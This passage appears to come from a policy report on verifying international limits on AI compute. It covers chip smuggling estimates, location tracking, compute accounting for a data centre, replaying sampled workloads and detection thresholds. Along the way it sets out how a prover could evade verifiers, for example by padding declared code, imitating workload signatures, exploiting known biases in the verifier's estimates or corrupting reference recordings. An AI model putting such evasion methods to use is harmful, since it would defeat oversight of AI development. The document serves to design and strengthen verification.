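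Searches of trade and purchase records have found little compared with the court cases. C4ADS, an American non-profit, identified 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026, according to *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Tom's Hardware).

Nuclear accounting offers a benchmark for what inspectors might achieve with full access. The U.S. National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) estimated that even if a country declared its stocks and opened its production records, the uncertainty would be at least 2% for plutonium and 4% for highly enriched uranium. For Russia, that came to about 2,000 significant quantities.

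A cheater couldn't safely hide an amount as large as the uncertainty in inspectors' estimates. Suppose a country has 100 tonnes of material and inspectors can estimate its stock to within 2 tonnes, with 95% confidence. If it leaves 0.4 tonnes out of its declaration, it has a 94% chance of escaping statistical detection. If it leaves out 2 tonnes, the chance falls to 50%. The study therefore took about a fifth of the uncertainty as the amount a cheater could confidently conceal. It estimated that Russia and the United States could each hide material for several hundred weapons, Britain, France and China for one or two dozen each, and Pakistan, Israel and India for one or two each at most. These figures leave out the added risk of being caught through informants, satellites or forged records.

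Small programmes also leave doubts. South Africa dismantled its six bombs, then gave the IAEA its production records and access to former staff, but the agency could confirm the declared uranium only to within about 25 kg, or one significant quantity.

Epoch AI estimated smuggling without records or access, and its interval for smuggled chips spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, when China's whole stock is about 2 million. A treaty that opened sales and factory records could narrow that interval a great deal. Chips are also harder to hide than plutonium in one respect, because they are useful only while they run, and running them takes power, cooling and people. Plutonium can sit in an ordinary warehouse with almost no staff. The National Academies thought informants were the surest way to find a secret stockpile, and even more valuable for finding secret production, which involves many more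 people. A secret data centre is closer to a production plant than to a stockpile.

### What location rules would change

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that tracks the location of advanced chips sent abroad or monitors the inventory. Congress is close to passing it. On 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass that bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

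Much depends on which mechanism the department chooses. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, points out that the House committee's version accepts "periodic" on-site audits as one option. That version doesn't require the audits to be random or unannounced, and it gives the department a year to impose the rule. Dummy servers allegedly defeated Super Micro's on-site audit in August 2025, but they could not have answered a signal that only a working chip can return.

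CSET's researchers also prefer such signals. They found that only physical inspections and ping-based checks were accurate and secure enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a follow-up, and says that nobody can know how much smuggling either method would deter.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), but he has nothing in writing. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United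 States to install software that can track their processors for government audits, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

The rule would do little about the chips already in China. For new exports, however, the department could replace a guessed detection rate with a measurement by counting the chips that had stopped responding. Even without smuggling, about 4,500 of every million chips would stop responding each year because of faults, at the 0.45% annual replacement rate that a small American study found. A smuggler who took fewer might pass them off as breakdowns unless owners had to hand in failed chips.

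## Balancing the compute books of one data centre

Once a verifier knows where a data centre is and how many chips it holds, it still has to check that the declared jobs explain what those chips did. Baker and colleagues give the most detailed account of how it could do this. This section uses the example of a hypothetical data centre with 100,000 identical accelerators, which has 72 million chip-hours available over a 30-day month. The results are illustrative, because no outside verifier is known to have balanced the compute books of a real data centre.

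### From inventory to balance

The verifier starts with a list of the chips and their peak speed, the most operations per second the hardware allows. It may not trust the manufacturer's figure for that speed if the manufacturer and the prover are in the same country. Baker and colleagues suggest testing the chips against known reference chips, or stripping a sample layer by layer and scanning the circuits.

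The verifier can start from cloud providers' existing records to find out when each chip was active. According to *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026), providers also monitor energy use and network traffic, but don't collect customers' code, data or training settings. The records therefore cover the chip time a customer used, but not the computation its declared jobs needed.

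To let the verifier count the operations in its declared work, the prover has to show its models, data and code to computers that both sides trust. The verifier can then calculate the number from the structure of the model and the amount of data it processed. It can also re-run parts of a job with software that counts operations, or read counters built into the chips. After converting the declared work into the same unit as the measured total, it compares the two.

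Electricity meters are one of several instruments a verifier could use. Baker and colleagues suggest putting them on the units that distribute power to each server, and protecting them with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. A few standard meters could cover a whole data centre, but the verifier would have to estimate how much of the reading came from cooling, networking and ordinary processors. Metering each chip avoids this, but may require a redesigned server with thousands of extra sensors. The meters are accurate. For example, the one used on a server with four H100s in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) had an accuracy of 0.07% plus 0.04% of its measuring range. The chips' built-in sensors are less useful because the prover controls the software that reads them, and because they typically report averages and take few samples, according to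 *PowerSensor3* (2025). Inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators.

### Why a chip's speed is hard to read from outside

A meter can show that a chip is running, but not how much it is computing. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation, the share of peak speed that a chip achieves, ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. A chip that spends most of its time waiting for data from memory does little arithmetic, even though nobody else can use it during that time.

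Power use alone doesn't show how many operations were run, because the energy used per operation varies. Some of the electricity goes into arithmetic, some into moving data, and some leaks away whatever the chip is doing. A higher clock speed raises the number of operations per second in proportion but raises power use faster. Energy per operation also depends on the length of the numbers. Nvidia's A100 has a peak of 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. The prover chooses most of these settings.

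Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* how much hidden computation a power record would fail to rule out, even with a perfect meter. Their measurements on A100s gave an upper bound of 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The bound can exceed the whole capacity because the hidden work may use shorter, faster number formats than the declared work. It also combines the most favourable value of every unknown, which a real prover might not achieve all at once. But one schedule designed to match the expected energy still hid at least 0.41 of capacity. The bound fell to 0.059 of capacity, or 5,900 accelerators in the hypothetical data centre, in the most restricted case, where the verifier could, among other things, re-run the declared work at the operating conditions it had observed.

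The number of operations in a training run depends on whether repeated calculations are counted. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later. Engineers therefore distinguish model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which counts only the operations the algorithm requires, from hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU), which includes the repeats. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run declared at 10²⁵ operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵.

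### Three ways to compare declared and measured use

Baker and colleagues propose three methods, which they label A, B and C. All three assume that the verifier has separately checked that the declared jobs took place.

| Method | Total use | Use explained by declared jobs |
|---|---|---|
| A: assume efficient execution | Active chip-hours | Declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × a high estimate of MFU) |
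| B: count hardware operations | Operations inferred from power and other measurements | Declared model operations × a low estimate of HFU/MFU |
| C: match physical signatures | Active chip-hours | Chip-hours whose power draw or data traffic matches a verified job |

Method A estimates how many chip-hours a competent engineer would have needed for the declared work. Suppose the hypothetical accelerators are H100s, each with a peak of about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the prover declares a training run of 10²⁵ model operations. Baker and colleagues say that developers commonly reach an MFU of around 50% in training. At that rate, the run accounts for 5.6 million chip-hours. If the prover's engineers reached only 40%, the run took 6.9 million, and an honest prover has about 1.4 million chip-hours it can't explain.

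If the verifier instead assumed an MFU of 40% and the prover reached 50%, the prover could hide 1.4 million chip-hours of undeclared work. This is why the verifier deliberately assumes a high MFU, and why less skilled developers would face the resulting false alarms. Baker and colleagues suggest giving these developers technical help to reach the assumed efficiency, but acknowledge that this would transfer technology, which may be politically awkward. It would also be difficult to apply to research, because a verifier can estimate the best achievable MFU from similar jobs, and a new kind of experiment may have none.

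With method B, the difficulty is instead deciding how many repeated operations to allow. If the verifier allows none, the honest prover in Scher and Thiergart's example can't account for 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the measured total. If it allows 1.5 hardware operations for each model operation, a prover that stored its results instead of recalculating them could hide the same amount. Baker and colleagues would have the parties agree on a maximum ratio. A ratio of one would make training considerably less efficient, but it wouldn't affect efficiency when a model is serving customers, because the two counts are normally equal then.

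Method B also requires the verifier to convert power readings into operations, and a given reading may fit several jobs. Baker and colleagues describe these possible jobs as a menu from which the prover shows that it ran one item. They also found a loophole. Suppose one server could have done either 100 units of work on job X or 200 on job Y, while a second could have done either 200 on X or 100 on Y. The prover claims the 100-unit job on each server but actually runs the 200-unit job on each. It can then produce everything it declared while hiding half its work. To close the loophole, the verifier would accept only claims that assign jobs to servers in a roughly efficient way.

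Method C avoids estimating utilisation. In Scher and Thiergart's version, inspectors get temporary access to the code and record measurements such as power draw and network activity while the prover runs its usual approved jobs. They look at the code again only if later readings stop matching these measurements.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this idea on a single Nvidia H200. He clamped a current probe to the chip's power supply, recorded 23.4 hours of activity, and trained a detector only on declared work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

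If each of a data centre's 100,000 accelerators raised a false alarm once every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour, which is too many. But that rate is estimated from a single alarm, so it is unreliable, and the verifier could ignore alarms that don't occur on many connected chips together. The test also used a small model on one chip, and Kimpson didn't let the operator adapt its disguises to the detector. He found a more serious weakness in the reference recordings. If the operator secretly ran training while the verifier was recording, the detector could miss later training without raising any alarm on declared work. When a declared type of work was missing from the recordings, the verifier would notice, because the detector usually raised constant alarms.

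Baker and colleagues point out that a prover might also compress a job into fewer chip-hours while imitating the signature of the original. Nobody knows how hard this would be. Scher and Thiergart think a prover could disguise the utilisation pattern of training at an extra cost of perhaps 20%, which a government could afford.

### What honest data centres lose

Many honest chip-hours produce no declared work, and idle time is probably the largest category of these. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity of 756 GPUs in a university cluster every second for 31 days. They sorted the GPU time occupied by jobs of two hours or more into three states, two of them idle. In "deep idle", a job has reserved the chip but loaded no program. In "execution-idle", a program is loaded but does almost nothing for at least five seconds,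 often because it is waiting for data.

Hardware failures are the other large category, because a big training job keeps thousands of chips in step, and a single fault can stop them all. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's report of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta (2026) estimate in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a job of that size would fail every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to restart. They developed a method that restarts only the affected part of the job. The table applies these figures to the hypothetical data centre, as if all its chips behaved the same way.

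| Cause of lost time | Share of time | Chip-hours lost out of 72 million |
|---|---|---|
| Deep idle (Lei and colleagues) | 24% | 17.3 million |
| Execution-idle (Lei and colleagues) | 15% | 10.8 million |
| Failures in a job on about 32,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | 3–5% | 2.2–3.6 million |
| Failures on about 100,000 GPUs, restarting everything | 56% | 40 million |
| Failures on about 100,000 GPUs, restarting one part | 20% | 14.4 million |

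The rows come from different systems and don't add up. A university cluster with many short experiments probably has more idle time than a company's, though a research lab's cluster may be similar to the university's.

These losses only cause a mismatch if the verifier can't measure them. If the prover's logs and the verifier's instruments both show that a failed job left 10,000 chips waiting for an hour, the verifier can subtract 10,000 chip-hours. The remaining mismatch is the error in its estimate of the losses. If the losses are 14.4 million chip-hours, an estimate that is off by a tenth produces an error of 1.4 million, or 2% of the month's total.

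General failure rates won't give that accuracy. *From Detection to Recovery* cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, compared with Meta's estimate of one every 18 minutes. If each failure stops all the chips for 10 minutes, the two estimates differ by 16 million chip-hours a month. The verifier would need the site's own failure records, but the prover has an interest in exaggerating the failures.

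Execution-idle time is harder to distinguish from work than deep idle time. One GPU in the study by Lei and colleagues drew about 35 watts with no program loaded and about 110 watts with an inactive program loaded. A simple meter could recognise the first state as idle, but might count the second as work. Hardware fault records also miss most failed jobs in a research cluster. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) examined about 1.4 million user jobs over two and a half years on a system with A100 and H100 chips. About a quarter didn't succeed, but GPU errors caused only 4,322 of the failures. A developer's declaration must therefore record what each job did before it stopped, rather than what its engineers had planned.

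The data centre's surroundings cause smaller variations. Baker and colleagues mention that Meta saw the speed of Llama 3's training vary by 1–2% with the time of day. This daily variation averages out over a full month, but if heat causes it, the effect of a hot summer would not.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose that after all these corrections the standard deviation of the monthly gap, sigma, is 2% of the available total, or 1.44 million chip-hours. The corrections above suggest that 2% would be hard to achieve. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 1.645 sigma, or about 2.4 million chip-hours. The verifier then has a 95% chance of detecting an undeclared use of 3.29 sigma, or about 4.7 million chip-hours, which is equivalent to about 6,600 accelerators running all month.

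A verifier could try to catch smaller amounts by adding up a year's balances but, as at a reprocessing plant, this helps only against random errors. In a data centre, these might come from the timing of hardware faults or an unusually large number of abandoned experiments. Over twelve months, their total grows only by a factor of √12, or about 3.5, while the available compute grows twelvefold. Systematic errors, which might come from a slightly wrong peak speed or an MFU estimate that is always too high, grow as fast as the compute. Kimpson and colleagues make the same distinction for power readings, where random meter noise averages out over time but uncertainty about how much energy each operation uses doesn't.

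Most real errors would be a mixture. If the two parts are independent, sigma for the pooled year, as a percentage of the year's compute, is

annual sigma = √(systematic² + random²/12)

where "systematic" and "random" are the two parts of the monthly sigma. In the table the monthly sigma is always 2%, but the systematic share of its variance (its square) differs. The last two columns give the undeclared use that the verifier would detect 95% of the time with 5% false alarms.

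| Systematic share of the variance | Detectable share of the year's compute | Accelerators running all year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 1,900 |
| 10% | 2.8% | 2,800 |
| 50% | 4.8% | 4,800 |
| All | 6.6% | 6,600 |

When systematic error makes up only a tenth of the monthly variance, the detectable amount is almost 50% larger than with purely random errors. No amount of further pooling could bring it below 2.1%.

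Most of the error at a large site would probably be systematic, or at least shared by many chips. Independent errors largely cancel out across 100,000 accelerators, so if the verifier's estimate for each chip were off by 30% in a random direction, the total would be off by only about 0.1%. A site-wide error of 2% must therefore come mainly from causes that affect many chips together, such as a common software setup or one very large job. Some of these causes change every month, but a wrong assumption about efficiency may persist for as long as the prover uses the same software.

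The prover may also know about an error that the verifier doesn't. Suppose the verifier's method always overstates the chip-hours used by declared jobs, by 2% of the total, and the prover discovers this. If there is no other error, the prover could run almost 5,300 undeclared accelerators all year and never set off an alarm. The calculation of detection probability treats the 2% error as random, but here the prover can rely on it. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem when an operator knows that a gauge reads high.

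To remedy this, the verifier could calibrate its estimates by running jobs of known size on the prover's own chips, as long as the prover couldn't predict which software settings the verifier would test. The verifier could also balance the books using more than one of Baker and colleagues' methods. A wrong estimate of MFU would distort method A but not method C, so a persistent disagreement between them would reveal an error that twelve months of pooled data could not.

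### Counting chip-hours or operations

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes compute accounting in operations, which is convenient because legal thresholds also count operations. A developer would show that none of its jobs contributed to a forbidden training run, and that the operations of all its jobs add up to the total capacity of its data centres. Taken literally, the operations would never add up to total capacity, because real jobs run well below peak speed. An honest developer at 50% utilisation would be left with half its capacity unexplained.

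To count operations, the verifier also has to know the utilisation of every chip. When cloud providers can't measure it, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* would let them apply a default value to the chip-hours they billed. If the default were 30% and a customer reached 45%, the provider would undercount that customer's operations by a third every month.

European regulators already accept errors of this size. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* compares two ways of estimating the operations in a training run, from the hardware used and from the model's parameters. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025 let developers use either approach if the result is accurate to within 30%. That may be accurate enough to decide whether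 a single model is near the 10²⁵ threshold. But in a balance for the hypothetical data centre, the same tolerance would allow 21.6 million chip-hours to go unexplained every month, as much as 30,000 accelerators provide running all month.

Chip-hours are a better unit for the balance. The available total depends only on the number of chips and the length of the month, so the prover can't change it by changing the number format or clock speed. Companies already buy and sell compute by the chip-hour, so a verifier can compare the total with invoices as well as with meters. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* includes a check of this kind, in which the provider adds up each customer's jobs and compares the total with the hours it billed.

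In chip-hours, an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a much faster one, so a site with mixed hardware needs a separate balance for each type, or a conversion to H100-equivalents. A chip-hour also yields more research as software improves. The number of operations in a chip-hour depends on utilisation, so for 100,000 H100s, the undetected margin of 4.7 million chip-hours is about 5 × 10²⁴ operations at 30% utilisation and twice that at 60%. A verifier could balance the site in chip-hours, then convert the largest amount that might be missing into operations, using the highest utilisation it thinks the prover could reach.

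Whichever unit the verifier uses, it needs to know how much computation the declared jobs really required. Baker and colleagues warn that a prover could pad its declared code with unnecessary instructions, run a leaner version, and use the hours saved for something else. The books would balance in either unit unless the verifier examined the code.

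## Re-running a sample of declared workloads

Compute accounts can balance even when some jobs are falsely labelled, such as a research experiment recorded as customer service. In the working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya expects totals such as the share of compute spent on training to be too little to show whether a developer obeys rules on which models may run and for what purposes. Cankaya proposes that the verifier instead check individual computations by re-running some of them.

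Re-running, or replaying, a declared workload is a useful test of its record because the same weights, input and settings should give the same numbers. If the record names the wrong model, the re-run should give different numbers.

### Records first, choice afterwards

In Cankaya's design, devices called network taps copy all traffic entering or leaving a group of AI servers. They turn the copy into hashes, the short codes that Shavit's snapshots also use, and send only the hashes to the verifier. The prover keeps the data and writes a manifest that lists what each stretch of traffic was, such as the answer to a particular request.

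Days or months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover must then bring the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside its own data centre. There are at least three groups of these computers, from separate suppliers: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each group does the same work:

1. It checks that the data gives the hash the verifier already holds, and that it fits the manifest.
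2. It re-runs the computation with the declared model and settings and compares the result with the recorded one.
3. It checks whether the rules allowed the computation.

The groups must reach the same verdict before any result leaves the room. If they find nothing wrong, the verifier learns only which hashes passed.

A small sample is informative because the prover has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will choose, so it can't prepare only those. The machine that re-runs the workloads also never receives the recorded results, so it can produce a match only by doing the calculation.

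The third step requires more judgement than the others. Software can easily check a model against a list of permitted ones, but it is harder to decide whether the model was used to help a customer or to do research. Cankaya suggests that AI "inspector agents" could read the data inside the isolated computers and release only a verdict, but lists their reliability as an open question. Under a cap on research compute, the two sides could disagree about a workload's label even if its replay matched perfectly.

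Nobody has built the whole system. It is best suited to serving models to customers, because a few hundred accelerators can do this as a self-contained group with fairly little traffic crossing its edge. Training uses many more chips, so the taps would have to surround an entire cluster or read its much faster internal links, and engineers are still testing whether that is practical.

### How many to re-run

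Let r be the share of computations that the verifier re-runs, and F the number of false records. If the verifier chooses at random and every re-run of a false record fails to match, then

detection probability = 1 − (1 − r)^F

This is the formula for sampling chips, with r in place of n/N. If the verifier re-runs one computation in 1,000, its chance of catching a prover is below 10% with 100 false records, 63% with 1,000, and 95% with 3,000.

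Suppose a replay server has 1% of a data centre's compute, and each replay takes ten times as much compute as the original because the verifier's machines must imitate the prover's chips. The server can then re-run one computation in 1,000, so a prover could expect to falsely declare roughly 1,000 computations before the first detection.

How much that matters depends on the size of each computation. Cankaya describes a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day, or about one GPU-second per request. 3,000 false requests would then amount to less than an hour of one GPU's time, so the verifier can replay far fewer requests and still catch any significant cheating. If it fixes the number of replays instead of the rate, the size of the fleet hardly affects the share of false records it can detect. The table shows the smallest share it would catch 95% of the time, and what that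 share amounts to in the hypothetical data centre with 100,000 accelerators.

| Replays | False share caught | Equivalent accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 2,950 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |

With 3,000 replays, the detectable amount is 100 accelerators, compared with about 6,600 for a monthly balance with a 2% error. Replay can test only recorded work, while the balance is used to detect unrecorded work. The last column is also based on the assumption that all records represent similar amounts of compute. An agreement could cap record size, or the verifier could sample larger records more often.

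Re-running a sample takes little compute. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that re-running 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) on a large model takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Those requests are about a hundred-thousandth of a day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Three server processors could do the arithmetic in a day, or about thirty if imitating a GPU's rounding takes ten times as much work.

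Cankaya's fallback is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the data. One published system took 803 seconds on a single GPU to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 100 GPUs, or 0.05% of the example fleet, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. A day without a failed proof would rule out a false share above 0.028% with 95% confidence. However, these proofs work on whole numbers, and getting them to reproduce a chip's exact rounding remains unsolved.

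### Why an honest replay can fail

The sampling arithmetic so far assumes that an honest record always matches its re-run. It may not, because chips round their results and the order of a sum can change the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right. It rounds each partial sum to 100, so the result is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101.

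A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the software and on how much work it receives at once. Servers process requests in batches whose size varies with demand. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, showed in September 2025 that varying batch sizes are the main reason a model can answer the same prompt differently even with random sampling turned off.

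Cankaya tested whether a replay could match exactly if the verifier knew the original conditions. With unmodified software on several types of Nvidia GPU, the results were identical to the last bit whenever the following were the same:

- the type of chip
- the model's exact weights
- the way the operator split the model across chips
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes while a model is running, and recording it takes one whole number per step. Different cards of the same type also produced matching results. The verifier may not need the same type of chip, because a program on ordinary processors reproduced all 71 million intermediate values it checked in one part of a small model.

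There were exceptions. Some software for compressed models adds numbers in whatever order the chip's circuits finish, so two runs under the same conditions can differ. A major update to Nvidia's software library changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%, so if an honest prover recorded the wrong version, nearly all the affected replays could fail an exact comparison. The experiments covered only inference, which means running finished models. Training often adds numbers in an order that varies between runs, although deterministic alternatives exist.

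Hardware faults can also cause innocent mismatches. Cankaya mentions a cosmic ray flipping a bit but gives no rate for such events, and wants tests to establish the typical false alarms before anyone relies on the system. No one has yet measured the rate of innocent mismatches for a working replay system.

### The price of repeatable results

Developers can avoid recording batch sizes by using software that gives the same result at any batch size, but it usually runs more slowly. Cankaya puts the throughput loss from Thinking Machines' method at about 20%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reports an overhead of about 34% when the team behind SGLang, a program for serving models, adopted the same approach. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes software that gives the same results however many chips share the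 model. One of its two components added 10–33% overhead and the other a further 5–30%.

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek claims "minimal performance overhead" for its deterministic software, but acknowledges that giving up a common optimisation may reduce performance. *CoRun* (2026) describes a different approach, which pads each calculation to a fixed size. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of software that works at any batch size.

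These tests used different models and workloads, so they don't show which method uses the least compute. But a 20% loss across the hypothetical data centre would equal 20,000 accelerators, whereas a replay server with 1% of the compute uses 1,000. Logging batch sizes would be a much better option if exact matching also works for training.

### Setting the alarm

A verifier can also accept approximate matches. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a method that re-runs a response with the recorded random seed and counts the tokens that differ. *DiFR* (2025) scores how far each token departs from the expected result. It measures performance at a false-positive rate of 1% because false positives may be damaging.

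Even a low rate of mismatches among true records weakens the check. Suppose the verifier re-runs 3,000 records and knows how often a true record fails to match. It sets the alarm at the lowest number of mismatches that an honest prover would reach less than 5% of the time. The last column shows what share of records would have to be false for the verifier to detect the cheating with 95% probability.

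| Honest records that fail | Expected in 3,000 replays | Mismatches that raise an alarm | False share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 7 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 30 | 40 | 0.7% |

If 1% of honest records fail, the smallest detectable amount in the hypothetical data centre rises from 100 accelerators to 700. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but one wrong version number could cause hundreds of failures at once and trigger an alarm when nobody had cheated.

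The thresholds apply to a single audit. If the verifier runs an audit every day, false alarms add up, as they do with frequent balances. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test that can run indefinitely while the chance of any false alarm stays below a set level.

In a simplified version, suppose 0.1% of honest records fail to match, and the verifier wants to detect a failure rate of 0.3%. The verifier starts with a score of 1, then multiplies it by 3 after each mismatch and by about 0.998 after each match. Each multiplier is the probability of that result at the 0.3% rate divided by its probability at the 0.1% rate. If the prover is honest, the expected score stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. After 3,000 replays, it takes nine mismatches to reach 20, whereas seven would raise an alarm in a single audit of the same size.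 The 5% limit holds only if the honest failure rate stays the same as in testing, and a software update could change it.

### Classifying the work of every chip

A classifier, a program that learns to recognise types of work from examples, is less precise than replay but covers every chip it monitors instead of a few computations. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained one on nine readings that Nvidia chips report, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. The data came from 1,404 runs of training, inference and other computing on nine types of GPU, about 117 GPU-hours in total.

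The classifier recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work, with an overall accuracy of 98.2%. These figures cover 1,396 runs, which must include most of the 421 runs in which Rahman and Tajdari disguised training, although they present the figures as results for undisguised work. Accuracy falls when an adversary disguises training, to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguises the classifier hadn't seen before.

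A 3% false-alarm rate is high for a whole data centre. If 1,000 of 100,000 accelerators were secretly training, the classifier would correctly flag 989 of them and wrongly flag about 3,030 others, so only about a quarter of the flagged chips would be training. The verifier could demand stronger evidence before flagging a chip, but would then miss more training. Like Shavit's snapshots, the classifier couldn't distinguish a model serving customers from the same model doing research.

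The method also depends on hardware that stops the operator from altering the chips' own readings. An external probe removes that dependence. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports 97% accuracy in distinguishing training, inference and non-AI work, based on 930 five-second recordings of a single H200's power use.

Kimpson's current-based detector learns only what declared work looks like, so it raises false alarms when honest work changes. In a small exploratory test, the detector used a reference recorded on one day and flagged 29% of the same type of work on other days. Its only false alarm in 8.8 hours came while the chip was idle. It raised none during text generation, but that test lasted less than half an hour, too short to rule out six false alarms an hour.

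### What an alarm proves

Kimpson points out that an alarm from this detector means a workload is undeclared, not necessarily that it is a violation, and compares the alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation. The detector reacts the same way to hidden training and to a harmless scientific program that someone forgot to declare.

Replay has a similar limitation, because a mismatch looks the same whatever caused it. A prover that can't produce data matching a hash has failed the audit outright. But if a re-run gives the wrong result, the prover may have recorded the wrong settings, the equipment may have malfunctioned, or the workload may not have been what the prover claimed. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. Cheating becomes less risky if the parties accept "malfunction" as an excuse every time, but false accusations will soon destroy the agreement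 if they treat every bug as a violation. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

A single alarm can be weak evidence of cheating even when the check is good. Suppose 100 of 2,000 provers cheat, and a check raises an alarm for 95% of cheats and 5% of honest provers. That makes 95 alarms for each group, so a prover that triggers an alarm is as likely to be honest as to be cheating.

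Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of steps, each with more disclosure and closer investigation, that always ends in a finding of technical error or malice. The working paper doesn't specify the steps, and Cankaya asks people with experience of nuclear, chemical and biological verification for suggestions. Baker and colleagues' list of responses to an alarm gives a general order for the steps.

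After a failed replay, the verifier could start with steps that take little effort and reveal little of the prover's data. It could repeat the re-run, because a passing fault in its own equipment probably wouldn't recur. It could then try other software versions and batch sizes, since rounding errors help identify the original setup. A match with the previous software version would suggest a clerical mistake. Next it could re-run other records from the same machine to check whether a faulty chip had caused several mismatches. If none of this explained the failure, the prover would have to show the verifier its maintenance logs, and then more of its data.

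Each step is another test with its own errors. Suppose a step clears 90% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 10% of the real ones. The 95 alarms about honest provers fall to about 10 and the 95 about cheats to about 86, so 90% of the remaining alarms are real. If a second step had the same accuracy and its errors were independent of the first's, 99% of the remaining alarms would be real, but the chance of catching a cheat and confirming it would have fallen from 95% to 77%.

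### When detection deters cheating

The whole design assumes a "covert adversary", a party that cheats only if it expects to stay hidden. The idea comes from a paper on cryptography by Aumann and Lindell. In Cankaya's summary, the threat of detection deters such a party when

detection probability × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If the chance of detection is 95%, the penalty has to be only slightly larger than the gain to deter cheating. At 63% it must be 1.6 times the gain, and at 20%, the IAEA's "low" planning level, it must be five times the gain. Sparse sampling can therefore be enough if the penalty is heavy.

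An alarm leads to a penalty only if the other parties accept that it means cheating. The probability that a violation is penalized is therefore the probability of detecting it times the probability that an investigation then confirms it. If the detection probability is 95% but investigators confirm only half of the real violations they investigate, the probability of a penalty is about 48%, and the penalty must be more than twice the gain to deter cheating.

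False accusations weaken deterrence too, because an honest party also risks the penalty. If it triggers an alarm with probability a, and investigators wrongly blame it with probability w, honesty costs it a × w × C on average, where C is the cost of being caught. Cheating pays less than honesty only when

(p × q − a × w) × C > G

where G is the gain. Suppose p is 20%, a is 5%, and investigators can't identify the cause of an alarm, so that they blame half of all alarms on cheating whatever the truth. C must then be more than 13 times G, instead of five. A heavier penalty could make up for the weak check, but it would also raise the expected cost of honesty to a third of what a cheat stands to gain, and some states might refuse to sign.

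With the two investigative steps above and an initial check that has a 95% chance of detection, the penalty has to be only 1.3 times the gain, and an honest party faces a wrongful finding about once in 2,000 checks. The gain is harder to estimate because it depends on what a given amount of hidden compute could achieve.

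## How much hidden compute would matter: the AI 2040 Plan A proposal

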